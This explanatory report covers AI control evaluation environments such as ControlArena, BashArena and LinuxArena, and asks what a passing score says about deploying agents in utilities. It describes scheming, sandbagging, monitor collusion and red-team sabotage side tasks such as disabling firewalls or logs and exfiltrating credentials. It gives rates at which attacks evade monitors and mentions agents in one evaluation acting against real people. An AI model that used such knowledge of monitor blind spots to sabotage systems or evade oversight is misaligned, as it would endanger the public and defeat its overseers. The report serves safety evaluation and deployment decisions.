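# Control evaluation environments such as ControlArena, and whether passing them can justify using AI in critical infrastructure

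## What is a control evaluation environment?

A control evaluation environment is a simulated workplace for testing an AI agent together with the safeguards around it. The agent gets ordinary jobs, such as fixing code or changing server settings, and has chances to cause specific harms that the testers chose beforehand. The testers count how often the safeguards would have stopped it. ControlArena is a library of such environments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, released it in October 2025.

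So far, mostly AI researchers run these tests, but the results may well reach people who run power grids and water systems. Suppose a vendor offers a water company an AI agent to plan maintenance, write reports and manage the company's cloud servers, and says the agent has passed its safety tests. The company has to decide whether to use the agent, how much access to give it, and how much the test results should influence those decisions.

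Offers like this are plausible. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for infrastructure operators. The agencies expect AI agents to automate routine tasks and improve maintenance schedules, and they note that some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in. They say language models mostly run on a utility's business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery.

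Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Much of it depends on operational technology, which is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An error in operational technology can injure someone, whereas an error in an office IT system such as billing costs money.

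CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" to mean only physical safety, so they would call a system unsafe if it could hurt people or damage property. An AI vendor who says a model passed safety tests may mean that it refuses to help build weapons. That claim could be true even if the vendor had no evidence about whether the model can control pumps without causing physical harm.

### Why test the safeguards?

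An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by calling tools, for example to run commands or edit files. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's bad decision can directly change a setting on a live machine.

Developers train agents to do what people want, but the training does not always work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against people's intentions, values or norms. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memo from the testing organisation Apollo Research to US defence and intelligence agencies, points out that a model can match its developer's intentions and still conflict with those of the customer who deploys it. Misalignment can also arise in training by accident or because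 somebody planted it there. The water company is a customer that did not train the model and has little means of checking what the training produced.

In the memo, Pistillo and Stix worry mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its goals or abilities. They acknowledged in October 2025 that scheming might not pose an imminent danger in the models of that time, but they expected the concern to grow as developers made models more capable and autonomous.

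Much alignment research tries to deal with this by training better models. AI control researchers assume that the training may have failed and that the model may be working against its operator. They ask whether the safeguards, meaning any measures people put in place to keep an AI system from causing harm, would still hold. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* gives several examples: following the agent's reasoning, requiring human approval for consequential actions, restricting access to sensitive resources, and keeping the ability to shut the agent down. Many designs also include a monitor, a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they are.

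AI control makes sense even if nobody believes the model is hostile, just as it makes sense for a water company to lock its control room without suspecting any particular contractor. UK AISI also considers control practical because it may reduce the risk without fundamental research breakthroughs, and developers already use simple forms of it. But AISI judges existing approaches insufficient for systems vastly better than humans at scheming.

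A control evaluation tests whether safeguards hold by having a red team, which plays the hostile model, attack defences run by a blue team. In the procedure in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario. Testers assume that trusted models, which are weaker, are not scheming, but they do not assume this about the stronger, untrusted models. Giving the red team control of every untrusted model matters most when the monitor is itself a strong model, because it could then collude with the agent it is monitoring.

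The red team can create its hostile agent by giving an ordinary model a harmful goal and telling it to get past the safeguards, or by training a model to pursue sabotage or deception. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report results from both methods, and gives Anthropic as an example of a company that trains deliberately misaligned models to check whether its own monitoring catches them.

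### Capability, propensity and control

The vendor's phrase "passed its safety tests" could refer to quite different kinds of tests. One harm the water company wants to rule out is the agent switching off security logging on the company's cloud servers, so that nobody can later see who did what.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers ask the agent outright to disable the logging, and give it good tools and instructions to draw out its best performance. According to *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a textbook chapter on evaluations, tests of dangerous capabilities put an upper bound on the risk, because a model that cannot do something even with help will not do it by choice either. The bound is only as reliable as the testers' effort, and it fails if the model underperformed on purpose. The test can also seldom rule out the risk from an agent that the water company would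 want to buy, because an agent that can administer servers competently can nearly always misconfigure them too.

A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave and nobody has told it to. Testers give the agent normal server work and access to the logging, and watch what it does. This seems closer to what the company wants to know, but a bad result is more useful than a good one. Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can positively guarantee that a model tends to behave as its developers or deployers intended. Testers can only look for misbehaviour, and they may find none because they looked in the wrong place.

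Propensity also depends on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines this for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. An organisation that controls all the agents can simulate them accurately because it knows their design. If the water company's agent negotiates with an electricity supplier's agent, the testers have to guess how the supplier's agent behaves or arrange a joint exercise with the supplier. In an open setting, where the agent could meet almost anyone, earlier test results become outdated. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more it has to rely on testing capability, which provides little reassurance when the agent is a competent server administrator.

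A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would stop an agent that was deliberately trying to cause harm. Here the testers tell the agent to disable the logging without getting caught. They switch on the monitor and the approval rules, run the exercise many times, and count how often the agent succeeds. The *AI Safety Atlas* chapter describes such tests as a combination of the other two kinds, in which the testers should bring out the model's greatest abilities and its worst tendencies at once. Because the testers assume that the model has turned on its operator, they don't have to predict whether it ever would, which is the main weakness of propensity testing.

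These categories overlap in practice. A model that cheats on a capability test reveals something about its propensities and may also spoil the capability measurement. Truthfulness depends on both capability and propensity, since a model has to know the facts before it can report them honestly. Control evaluations also don't make propensity tests redundant. Pistillo and Stix want agencies to run both, and compare the safeguards to a second parachute in case tests for scheming fail to catch a misaligned model.

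### What a pass covers

Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. A control evaluation tests a system: the agent, its monitor, its access limits, the rules for approval and, if the test includes them, the people who respond to alarms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats the rate at which models get past the controls as a direct measure of how much real opportunity for harm remains "given existing safeguards". A vendor who shortens the result to one line in a sales document could easily omit that qualification.

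The company therefore learns nothing about the model's goals from a pass, because the testers ordered the attacks or trained the model to make them. A well-behaved model and a scheming one could get the same score if both attacked equally well on request. Likewise, a failure is evidence of a weakness in the defences, but not that the vendor's model is hostile.

A pass also doesn't carry over to the same model under different safeguards. If an operator switches to a cheaper monitor, or drops human approvals because they slow down the night shift, the old score no longer applies. Following good security advice can have the same effect. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on the operator's own premises, or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. If the monitor in the vendor's test ran in that cloud, cutting the connection might also cut off the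 monitor, and the operator would then be running an agent that nobody had tested without it.

The reason for a pass also matters, and the *AI Safety Atlas* chapter gives several possibilities. There may have been a hard barrier, such as an air gap, where no network connects the agent to the system it could damage. The monitor may have caught the attempts. Or the model may have been too weak an attacker to succeed, which, according to the chapter, was still true of the most elaborate kinds of sabotage in 2025. A pass that depends on the model's weakness can stop being valid when the vendor releases a better model, even if every safeguard stays the same.

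The chapter suggests that a model that lacks the ability to attack might be safer to deploy with light monitoring than one that makes sophisticated attempts and gets caught. That is reasonable for the current model, but it is a poor basis for planning at a utility that expects regular upgrades, because light monitoring would still be in place when a stronger model arrived. A better response to finding that a model can't attack, which the chapter also gives, is to build up detection before that ability appears.

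Even if the model and safeguards stay the same, passing a simulation supports a claim about real use only under certain conditions. Pistillo and Stix take two of these conditions from earlier research on control. The red team must have been at least as good at defeating the safeguards as a misaligned model could be, and the safeguards must be likely to work at least as well in real use as they did in the simulation. A water company can't tell from a score alone whether either condition is met.

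### Where ControlArena came from

For some years, research groups had to build their own simulated workplace for each control experiment, which took time and money. The field also lacked shared tools that would make experiments easy to repeat. UK AISI's launch announcement, *Introducing ControlArena*, gives these problems as the reason for creating the library. AISI hoped a common platform would cut development time and help researchers share and reproduce results.

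UK AISI launched ControlArena on 22 October 2025. It was a joint effort with several other organisations, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that did much of the early work on AI control. AISI had already described it in April as a growing suite of environments, and by October researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere had used it.

The ControlArena library supplies ready-made settings, each a simulated workplace with its own code, services, tools, tasks and scoring. Each setting has main tasks, which are the legitimate work, and side tasks, which are specified harms the agent could cause while doing that work. ControlArena runs on Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models. It can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from reaching real systems.

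One of the settings involves computing infrastructure, rather than physical infrastructure like the water company's. The agent updates the configuration of cloud services, and the side task is to weaken their security, for example by disabling logs. This resembles the server work in the vendor's offer fairly closely, but software settings like this one leave out most of what matters about a pumping station.

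AISI also had a different threat in mind. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda, warns that a misaligned model might need only a few actions inside an AI company's most critical code to escape human control. The agenda therefore calls for settings that imitate the systems of a leading AI developer. A utility has different equipment and can fail in different ways. Extending the method to a utility may be worthwhile, but results from AI companies' codebases do not automatically apply there.

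AISI released ControlArena as a research library, not a certification scheme. In *Our Research Agenda*, UK AISI says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The ControlArena announcement is an invitation to researchers in AI safety, cybersecurity and machine learning, with a tutorial for beginners. It contains no pass mark and no offer to approve products. So a vendor who reports that an agent "passed ControlArena" is reporting the result of an experiment in which someone chose the setting, the monitor and the passing score. Pistillo and Stix want US agencies to fix their acceptable failure rates before testing begins, which would at least prevent anyone from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. They also concede that evaluators are not yet close to identifying a precise threshold for scheming, and would use such rates mainly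 to rule out systems that clearly fall short.

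## How is a test environment like ControlArena built?

When UK AISI launched ControlArena, it used the cloud-configuration setting to explain how the library works. In this example, an experimenter wants to know whether a powerful AI coding assistant can safely write the files that determine which servers a cloud provider runs, who can access them and what gets logged. A misaligned assistant might switch off the logs or write access rules that let in too many people. To test for this, the experimenter needs a setting, instructions for how the agent should behave, a monitor, and a rule for what happens when the monitor finds something suspicious. ControlArena keeps these parts separate, so the experimenter can try a different monitor without rebuilding the setting.

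### The workplace and its tasks

In AISI's example, the setting contains the cloud configuration files, the tools for editing them, and programs that score the result. An early ControlArena setting called Infra uses Kubernetes, a common system for running applications across a group of computers, known as a cluster. The April 2025 version of the *ControlArena* page on PyPI, a public catalogue of Python software, lists four main tasks. In AddUnitTests, the agent writes automatic checks for code that trains an AI model. In AimSetup, it sets up a server that tracks training experiments, and in PrometheusSetup, a tool that collects performance figures from running applications. In HelmChartRefactor, it tidies up the templates that install software on the cluster.

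There were two side tasks. In one, the agent reaches resources in parts of the cluster that should be closed to it. In the other, it moves cloud login credentials to places inside the cluster where they don't belong. Either side task works with any of the four main tasks, which makes eight combinations. The developers were aiming for thousands, across about ten environments. The experimenter has to supply a running cluster, though a small one on a single computer is enough.

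Each task has a scorer, a program that checks whether the agent accomplished it. The main-task scorer measures how useful the agent was, and the side-task scorer checks whether the harm occurred. Experimenters need both because a safeguard that blocked every action would prevent the harm but also stop the agent from doing any useful work.

The timing of the scoring can matter too. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov (2026), in *Control OSWorld*, used ControlArena to build a setting for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Their scorer checks for the harm after every action, so they know at which step the agent completed it and can tell whether the monitor raised the alarm in time to prevent it. They couldn't tell this from a scorer that ran only at the end.

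### Honest runs, attack runs and alarms

ControlArena calls whatever determines a model's behavior during a test a "policy". The untrusted policy uses the powerful model, and the trusted policy uses the weaker one, which writes worse code. The powerful model works on the same main task in two modes. In honest mode it receives only that task, and in attack mode it also receives the side task and instructions to do it covertly. In Control OSWorld, the modes differ only in the prompt, which the monitor never receives.

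The honest runs are needed to measure false alarms. Without them, a monitor that flagged everything would look effective because it would catch every attack, even though its false alarms would make it unusable.

An attack policy can be a fixed series of tool calls, which ControlArena replays without a live model. Early versions included tools that let people record their own solutions. Replaying the same run lets an experimenter compare two monitors on identical evidence. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how they had produced the attacks.

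The monitor gives each run, or each action, a suspicion score. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov tried both, with one monitor that reads the complete run and scores it once, and another that scores each action after the agent has chosen it but before the computer carries it out. Only the second can prevent harm. If the water company's agent turned off security logging, a monitor of complete runs could prompt someone to turn it back on, but the records for the time in between would be missing.

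Monitors also differ in what they can see. In Control OSWorld, monitors saw various combinations of the agent's actions, its visible text and screenshots of the desktop, but never its private reasoning. A vendor who reports a detection rate should therefore say when the monitor gave its score and what it could see.

The micro-protocol, as AISI calls it, determines what happens after an alarm. In AISI's example, the experimenter chooses "defer to trusted", which uses the powerful model's code if the suspicion score is low. If the score is too high, the system discards that code and uses the weaker model's version, so the job still gets done, though less well. Other designs have a trusted model edit the suspicious code, or require a person to approve it. A macro-protocol is a rule that covers many tasks, such as shutting the agent down after repeated suspicious attempts.

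### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect, AISI's testing software, connects these parts. For each run, it creates a new sandbox, copies in the files and runs any setup script. The agent then picks a tool, and Inspect passes the command to the sandbox and returns the output. The agent uses the output to decide its next step, and continues until it submits its work or reaches a limit, which was 75 steps in Control OSWorld. Because each run has its own sandbox, logs that an agent disables in one run still work in the next.

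The sandbox is usually a container, a software package that runs isolated from the rest of the machine. Inspect can create containers with Docker, a standard tool for this, or on a Kubernetes cluster, and it also supports full virtual machines. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains that the code of the tools and scorers runs in the main evaluation program, and only the commands they send to the sandbox run inside it.

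How well the container isolates the agent depends partly on the setting's builder. Inspect's default Docker configuration has no network access. Many settings need several connected services, so their builders write their own configuration, which replaces the default. Docker then allows outgoing internet connections unless the builder switches them off. AISI also warns against relying on a restricted user account inside the container to confine an adversarial model. It tightened its own controls on internet access in 2026, after agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

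Inspect keeps a log of each run. ControlArena's analysis tools can load these logs and estimate how a macro-protocol would have performed, such as a rule to shut the agent down after its third suspicious action. For a customer like the water company, the logs are much more useful than the score because they show which harms the testers tried, which monitor they used and what it flagged.

### What the library contains

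ControlArena's three settings in May 2025 were Infra, Bash and Apps. In Bash the agent runs commands to solve problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and in Apps it solves programming problems while the monitor looks for backdoors. By the launch in October, the library also had the cloud-configuration setting from AISI's example. Redwood Research then added BashArena, a much larger collection of system administration tasks. Control OSWorld, from October 2026, uses ControlArena's interfaces and extends the method to desktop software.

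The library changed quickly in its first year. The release history on piwheels' *control-arena* page lists 51 versions between 25 March and 1 December 2025, when version 11.4.0 came out. The first part of the version number rose from 1 to 11 in about seven months. By the usual convention, an increase in that number means that code written for the previous version may stop working. Citations of ControlArena results should therefore give the version as well as the setting.

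Early versions of ControlArena mostly covered harms to AI companies. In May 2025, its PyPI page listed four categories: stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing secrets such as passwords, running unauthorised copies of an AI inside the company, and sabotaging research. Of these, a water company would worry mainly about stolen secrets. AISI asks researchers for further settings and suggests software engineering, command-line work and machine-learning experiments.

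Results from such settings reach customers through system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model. According to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all included control-style evaluations in recent system cards. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, name BashArena and LinuxArena as examples of the settings that developers typically use, so a vendor who quotes a control result is fairly likely to be relying on one of these two or something similar.

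### What a good setting requires

Redwood released BashArena in 2025 and described its design in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The agent administers a Linux computer by typing commands. BashArena has 637 main tasks, including 120 in system monitoring, 88 in data processing, 68 in database automation and 65 in security. A task takes about 50 rounds of tool calls on average. The four side tasks are to download and run malware, send sensitive data to an outside server, give an unauthorised user full administrator rights, and disable the firewall.

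Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* treats a control evaluation as a game in which each team looks for the easiest way to win. If the setting has a loophole that no real workplace would have, one of the teams will find it, and the result will reflect the loophole. Most of the design requirements are meant to close such loopholes.

**The main tasks have to be hard.** If the weaker, trusted model could do the work just as well, the blue team would simply use it, and there would be no risk left to study. Redwood therefore measures a safeguard's usefulness on a scale between the two models:

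usefulness = (P − P_T) / (P_U − P_T)

Here P is the main-task score with safeguards on, P_T is the trusted model's score, and P_U is the untrusted model's score without safeguards. Suppose the trusted model scores 40%, the untrusted model 60%, and the untrusted model under safeguards 55%. The usefulness is then 15/20, or 0.75. If the two models were only two points apart, one point of random variation would move the result by 0.5, so a wide gap also makes the measurement more reliable.

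Writing hundreds of hard tasks by hand is expensive, so Redwood had a language model write them and then improve them over several rounds of criticism. The tasks are worse than human contractors would have written. Redwood accepted this because a control setting only has to show that one model is better than another, while a capability benchmark has to measure how good each model is.

Redwood found that the models of the time could not write reliable side tasks, so it made all four by hand. That limitation has since eased. For Control OSWorld, one AI agent drafted the side tasks, another judged them, and a person reviewed the doubtful cases, which produced 81 side tasks for 318 main tasks. In 27 pairs, however, causing the harm automatically spoils the main task. For instance, one side task is to delete everything in a document that the agent was supposed to convert to lowercase. Sanchez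 del Rio and Terekhov leave those pairs out when they report main-task success.

**The main task must require the same permissions as the harmful side task.** If an agent could do its job without internet access, the blue team would cut the connection, which would prevent data theft over the internet. Redwood designed BashArena's side tasks first, then had the model write main tasks that require the same permissions. Nearly all of the main tasks did require them.

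**Scorers should check effects.** An early version of BashArena had a dummy process in place of a real firewall, and the scorer checked for a list of specific ways to disable it. The blue team knows how the scorer defines each harm, so its monitor only had to watch for the items on the list. Redwood now recommends checking the effect, such as whether network traffic gets through. Many different changes to a computer can have that effect, and to notice them a monitor has to understand what the agent is doing.

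**The harm should never happen by accident.** Redwood wants anyone who finds a side task in the records to be certain that the agent was attacking, which is what it means by a "high-stakes" setting. This requirement conflicts with the previous one, because a harm that can happen in many ways is also more likely to happen by mistake. When Redwood ran two models honestly on all 637 tasks, each opened the firewall once by loosening the rules too far while trying to fix a connection problem. Neither triggered any of the other harms.

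Later work suggests that the firewall task is a weak spot. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage, used a language model to label each step the agents took. The model marked at least one step as sabotage in 7% to 24% of the honest BashArena runs, depending on the agent, and almost all of these steps concerned the firewall. One cause was a labelling rule that counted removing any blocking rule as weakening the firewall, even if that rule was part of the main task's setup and did not affect incoming traffic. These figures are not comparable with Redwood's, because the agents were different and the labels applied to single steps. They do illustrate how honest work can be labelled as sabotage when testers define a harm by its method rather than its effect.

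This requirement also limits what we can learn about a utility from such settings. One of the harms in AISI's own example is an access rule that lets in too many people, but honest administrators often write such rules too. At a water company, many damaging actions could be either sabotage or a mistake. Redwood assumes that an attack is always recognised once somebody examines it, and acknowledges that this is one extreme of a spectrum.

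**The agent must not see the tests for its main task.** BashArena has about 12 tests per main task. If the blue team had them, it could allow the agent to run only those tests. Testing is one of the few activities that give an agent a good reason to run fairly arbitrary code, so this restriction would make attacks much harder. Providing the tests would also be unrealistic, since an employer normally describes a job in words and has no finished test suite. BashArena's agents get a written description, plus details such as the expected file names.

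### The internet flaw in BashArena

Hiding the tests unexpectedly meant that an agent could pass some of them only by guessing, because the written descriptions were sometimes incomplete. Each task had a dozen tests, so if an agent had to pass them all, a single impossible test would have made the whole task impossible. Redwood therefore decided to score agents by the share of tests they passed.

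Because BashArena gives partial credit, a model can score well on the main tasks without some of the access it would need to do harm. Most of the main tasks involve the internet, but only a fraction of the individual tests check anything that depends on it. When Redwood removed internet access, the main-task score fell only from 59% to 55%, while three of the four side tasks became impossible. Redwood could find no set of permissions that prevented the fourth, which involves administrator rights, without making the untrusted model less useful than the trusted one.

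The blue team could exploit the same weakness without changing the permissions. It could tell the agent to skip all internet features and accept a lower score, or have the trusted model write the sensitive parts. The second option works whenever those parts are simple enough for a weaker model, as they often are in BashArena.

Redwood changed the rules for the blue team rather than repair the flaw, because a repair would have meant redesigning the tasks. The blue team may not alter the agent's permissions during a run, and it should avoid defences tailored to the four known harms, since real defenders have no complete list of what might go wrong. Redwood admits that the second rule is difficult to follow strictly, and warns that some protocols, including defer-to-trusted, may still look better in BashArena than they should. Defer-to-trusted is a natural choice for a newcomer to ControlArena,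 because AISI's introductory example uses it.

For a water company, losing four percentage points of performance to make three serious harms impossible looks well worth it. Redwood treats a simple measure that removes most of the danger as a defect in a test environment, because it leaves nothing interesting to study. It says it concentrates on deployments where better safeguards could make a difference, and leaves out those that are low-risk, easy to secure or hopeless, so a BashArena score doesn't estimate the risk in a typical workplace. If the company can do without the agent's internet connection, it should cut the connection before working on monitors.

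### LinuxArena

BashArena's tasks run on a single machine, and its four harms are few enough for the blue team to prepare for each one. LinuxArena is larger in both respects. *LinuxArena*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes 10 public environments and another 10 that its developers keep private, with 906 main tasks and 92 side tasks. The side tasks include stealing data and bypassing access controls. The paper calls LinuxArena the largest and most diverse control setting for software engineering agents so far, and reports that both attackers and defenders still have room to improve.

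Agents in LinuxArena work on live systems made up of several services. One environment is a social media application with no separate development server, so the agent's changes take effect in the running application immediately. This is closer to the water company's situation than a folder of code is. The other public environments listed in LinuxArena's documentation include a team chat application, a web scraper, a pipeline for processing recordings and a registry of AI models. Another simulates a clinical trial of a tuberculosis vaccine, in which blood tests show whether participants are reacting badly. It has 87 main tasks and 5 side tasks, and it comes closest to critical infrastructure, though the agent still only handles software and data.

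The task counts in the documentation add up to 918 main tasks and 83 side tasks, which differs slightly from the paper, as expected for a collection that is still changing. Two people who both say they used LinuxArena may therefore have run slightly different tests.

Redwood notes in connection with BashArena that people who can see the list of harms while developing safeguards tend to fit the safeguards to it, often without meaning to. Redwood suggests showing them only some of the side tasks and testing the safeguards on the rest. Ten private environments that the blue team has never seen could serve the same purpose, provided that the testers use them. A vendor who reports results only from the public half provides weaker evidence that its safeguards work.

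### General lessons and a limited working life

Redwood designs its settings with future deployments in mind, in which AI agents will have more dangerous permissions and people will be able to check a smaller share of their work. Nobody knows those deployments in detail. Redwood hopes to learn which strategies look promising and which factors matter most. It does not expect a setting to predict how often sabotage would succeed in a particular company.

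To test how well results carry over from one environment to another, Olmo and colleagues treated LinuxArena as a stand-in for a real deployment and used 1,000 attacks in BashArena to predict how safe it would be under five different monitors. They assumed that reviewers could check 5% of runs. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a simulation based on LinuxArena's own tasks and code. Both environments consist of software work on Linux computers, and the attacking model and monitors were the same in each. A water company's systems presumably differ more from either environment than the two differ from each other.

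Olmo and colleagues therefore call such settings indirect evidence about real deployments. They add that even a correct average could mislead, because an attacker that can choose when to act will wait for an unusually good opportunity. A safeguard that works well across hundreds of test tasks might still miss the one opening in a particular company's systems.

Settings also become outdated. Redwood had to forbid some unrealistic tactics that it could not prevent through the setting's design, and it expects more capable models to find new ones, or gaps in the existing rules. A setting also stops being informative once a trusted model can do nearly all of its main tasks. Control OSWorld takes its main tasks from OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark on which Claude Mythos 5 already scores 85%. A stronger model can gain at most 15 points on that, so the setting will soon need harder tasks.

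## What do the scores mean, and what can a run of clean tests prove?

A vendor's report on a control evaluation should show how much work the agent got done with the safeguards in place, how often they stopped an attack, and how often they raised a false alarm.

Work is usually measured by usefulness, on a scale where the weaker, trusted model scores 0 and the untrusted model without safeguards scores 1. A company that gave all its work to the trusted model would have a usefulness of 0 and, by assumption, complete safety. Usefulness can fall below 0 if the safeguards interrupt so much work that the company would do better with the trusted model alone.

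### Safety and undetected sabotage

The undetected sabotage rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent completes the harmful side task without being flagged:

undetected sabotage rate = (attacks that succeed without an alarm) / (all attacks)

Researchers also report "safety", but they don't all calculate it the same way. *BashArena* (Kaufman, Lucassen and colleagues) defines it as the probability that the monitor detects an attack before it succeeds. *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the number of attacks caught by the number caught or successful. This leaves out attacks that failed unnoticed.

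Suppose an agent attacks 100 times. The monitor catches 60, 20 succeed unnoticed, and 20 fail unnoticed because the agent made a mistake. The undetected sabotage rate is 20%. Safety is 60% by the wording in *BashArena* and 60/80, or 75%, by the LessWrong formula. Subtracting the undetected sabotage rate from 100% would give 80%.

BashArena's main result is 74% safety and 26% undetected sabotage. These add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for attacks that failed unnoticed. Either there were none, or the researchers left them out or counted them as safe. Leaving them out is more cautious than counting them as safe, because a more capable agent might succeed where this one made a mistake. A water company considering an agent should ask the vendor how many attacks were caught, how many succeeded undetected, and how many failed unnoticed.

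### False alarms per step and per run

The testers choose the suspicion score at which a monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also flags more honest work. Safety figures therefore apply only at a particular false positive rate, which testers can measure in two ways:

false positive rate per step = (honest steps flagged) / (all honest steps)

false positive rate per run = (honest runs with at least one flag) / (all honest runs)

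The rate per run is nearly always much higher, because a long run gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake. If each honest step has the same chance *f* of causing an alarm, and the steps are independent, a run of *k* steps has no alarms with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The rate per run is then

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

BashArena runs take about 50 steps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per step, the formula gives about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm per run, which matches the figures that Redwood Research reports. At 1% per step, the chance is about 39%, and it would be 63% for a run of 100 steps.

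Real steps are not fully independent. A legitimate but unusual job may cause several alarms in one run, so fewer runs get flagged than the formula predicts. With 50 steps and a rate of 1% per step, the share of flagged runs could be anything from 1%, if the monitor flags every step of each flagged run, to 50%, if no run gets more than one flag. The vendor can avoid this uncertainty by counting the flagged runs directly.

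### Comparing BashArena with LinuxArena

BashArena's 26% comes from attacks by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor and a threshold that flagged 4% of honest runs. *LinuxArena* reports 42% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5 Nano as the monitor and a threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps.

The two figures allow very different numbers of false alarms, so the 16-point gap between them doesn't show how much harder LinuxArena is to defend. If LinuxArena's runs also had 50 independent steps, its monitor would have flagged about 39% of honest runs, roughly ten times BashArena's rate. Reducing that to BashArena's 4% would require a higher threshold, which could let more attacks through but not fewer. Under those assumptions, LinuxArena's undetected sabotage rate would then be at least 42%, and probably higher.

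Even then, nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to the environments, because the attacking models, monitors and harms also differed. To find out, testers would have to run the same attacker and monitor in both environments, with thresholds set to flag the same share of honest runs.

The researchers used weak models for both monitors. A company might well use a stronger one, so neither figure is an estimate of the best protection available. Newer attacking models would also change the results.

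BashArena's rules helped each side in some ways. The monitor had a description of all four harms and could read everything the agent had done so far, except its private reasoning. It scored each action before the computer carried it out. The attacker had to attempt whichever harm the testers assigned, even if the main task offered a poor opportunity for it. Kaufman and colleagues expect that attackers would do significantly better if they could choose. They also suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the models they tried partly because they had refined their instructions while working with it.

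The attacker's skill can matter more than any of this. *LinuxArena* also includes human-written attacks, 97% of which succeeded undetected against the same GPT-5 Nano monitor. A vendor could truthfully report either 42% or 97% for that monitor, depending on whose attacks it used. The 97% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know how badly the monitor could fail.

The harm that a rate like 26% allows also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack, and each attack independently has a 26% chance of success. The agent would then complete an average of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, harmful acts before the shutdown, and its chance of completing three in a row would be under 2%. That might be tolerable if each act were minor and easy to reverse. If a single act could do lasting damage, the first attempt would still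 have a 26% chance of causing it.

### What false alarms cost

Somebody has to review the flagged runs. If agents complete 10,000 runs a day and the monitor flags 4% of the honest ones, staff will have about 400 to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or more than twelve people working eight-hour days. If the monitor flags 39% instead, they will have about 3,900 reviews a day. A water company with 200 runs a day would have about 8 reviews at the lower rate and 78 at the higher one.

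Redwood considers reviewing 4% of runs unrealistic for most deployments and suggests that 1% or even 0.1% may be more plausible. For runs of 50 steps, a 1% limit allows about one false alarm in 5,000 steps, and a 0.1% limit allows about one in 50,000. Redwood reports results at 4% partly because lower rates are hard to measure. Among 637 honest runs, 4% is about 25 runs, 1% is about 6, and 0.1% is less than one. Testers would need many more honest runs to set a threshold for the 0.1% limit.

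The reviewers also need to know how many of the alarms are likely to be real. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gives the standard formula:

share of alarms that are real = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of runs that contain an attack, *t* is the share of attacks flagged, and *f* is now the false positive rate per run. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and the monitor performs as it did in BashArena, with *t* at 74% and *f* at 4%. On a typical day the company would face one attack, which the monitor would have a 74% chance of flagging, and 400 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real.

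Human reviewers would then have to recognise the real one. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage*, human auditors considered sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments, but also in 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors performed the same way, only 1.6% of the assignments they flagged would contain sabotage. Control evaluations such as BashArena assume that a reviewer always recognises an attack, so their scores exclude these errors.

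When the auditors had to be at least 90% confident to flag an assignment, their false alarms fell to none across the 49 honest assignments, but they caught only 2 of the 55 sabotaged ones. According to the study, having no false alarms in 49 cases does not establish that the false alarm rate is zero. The same caution applies when a vendor reports that nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record can show

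If the true chance of failure is *p* in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and advises using it for more than 30 cases.

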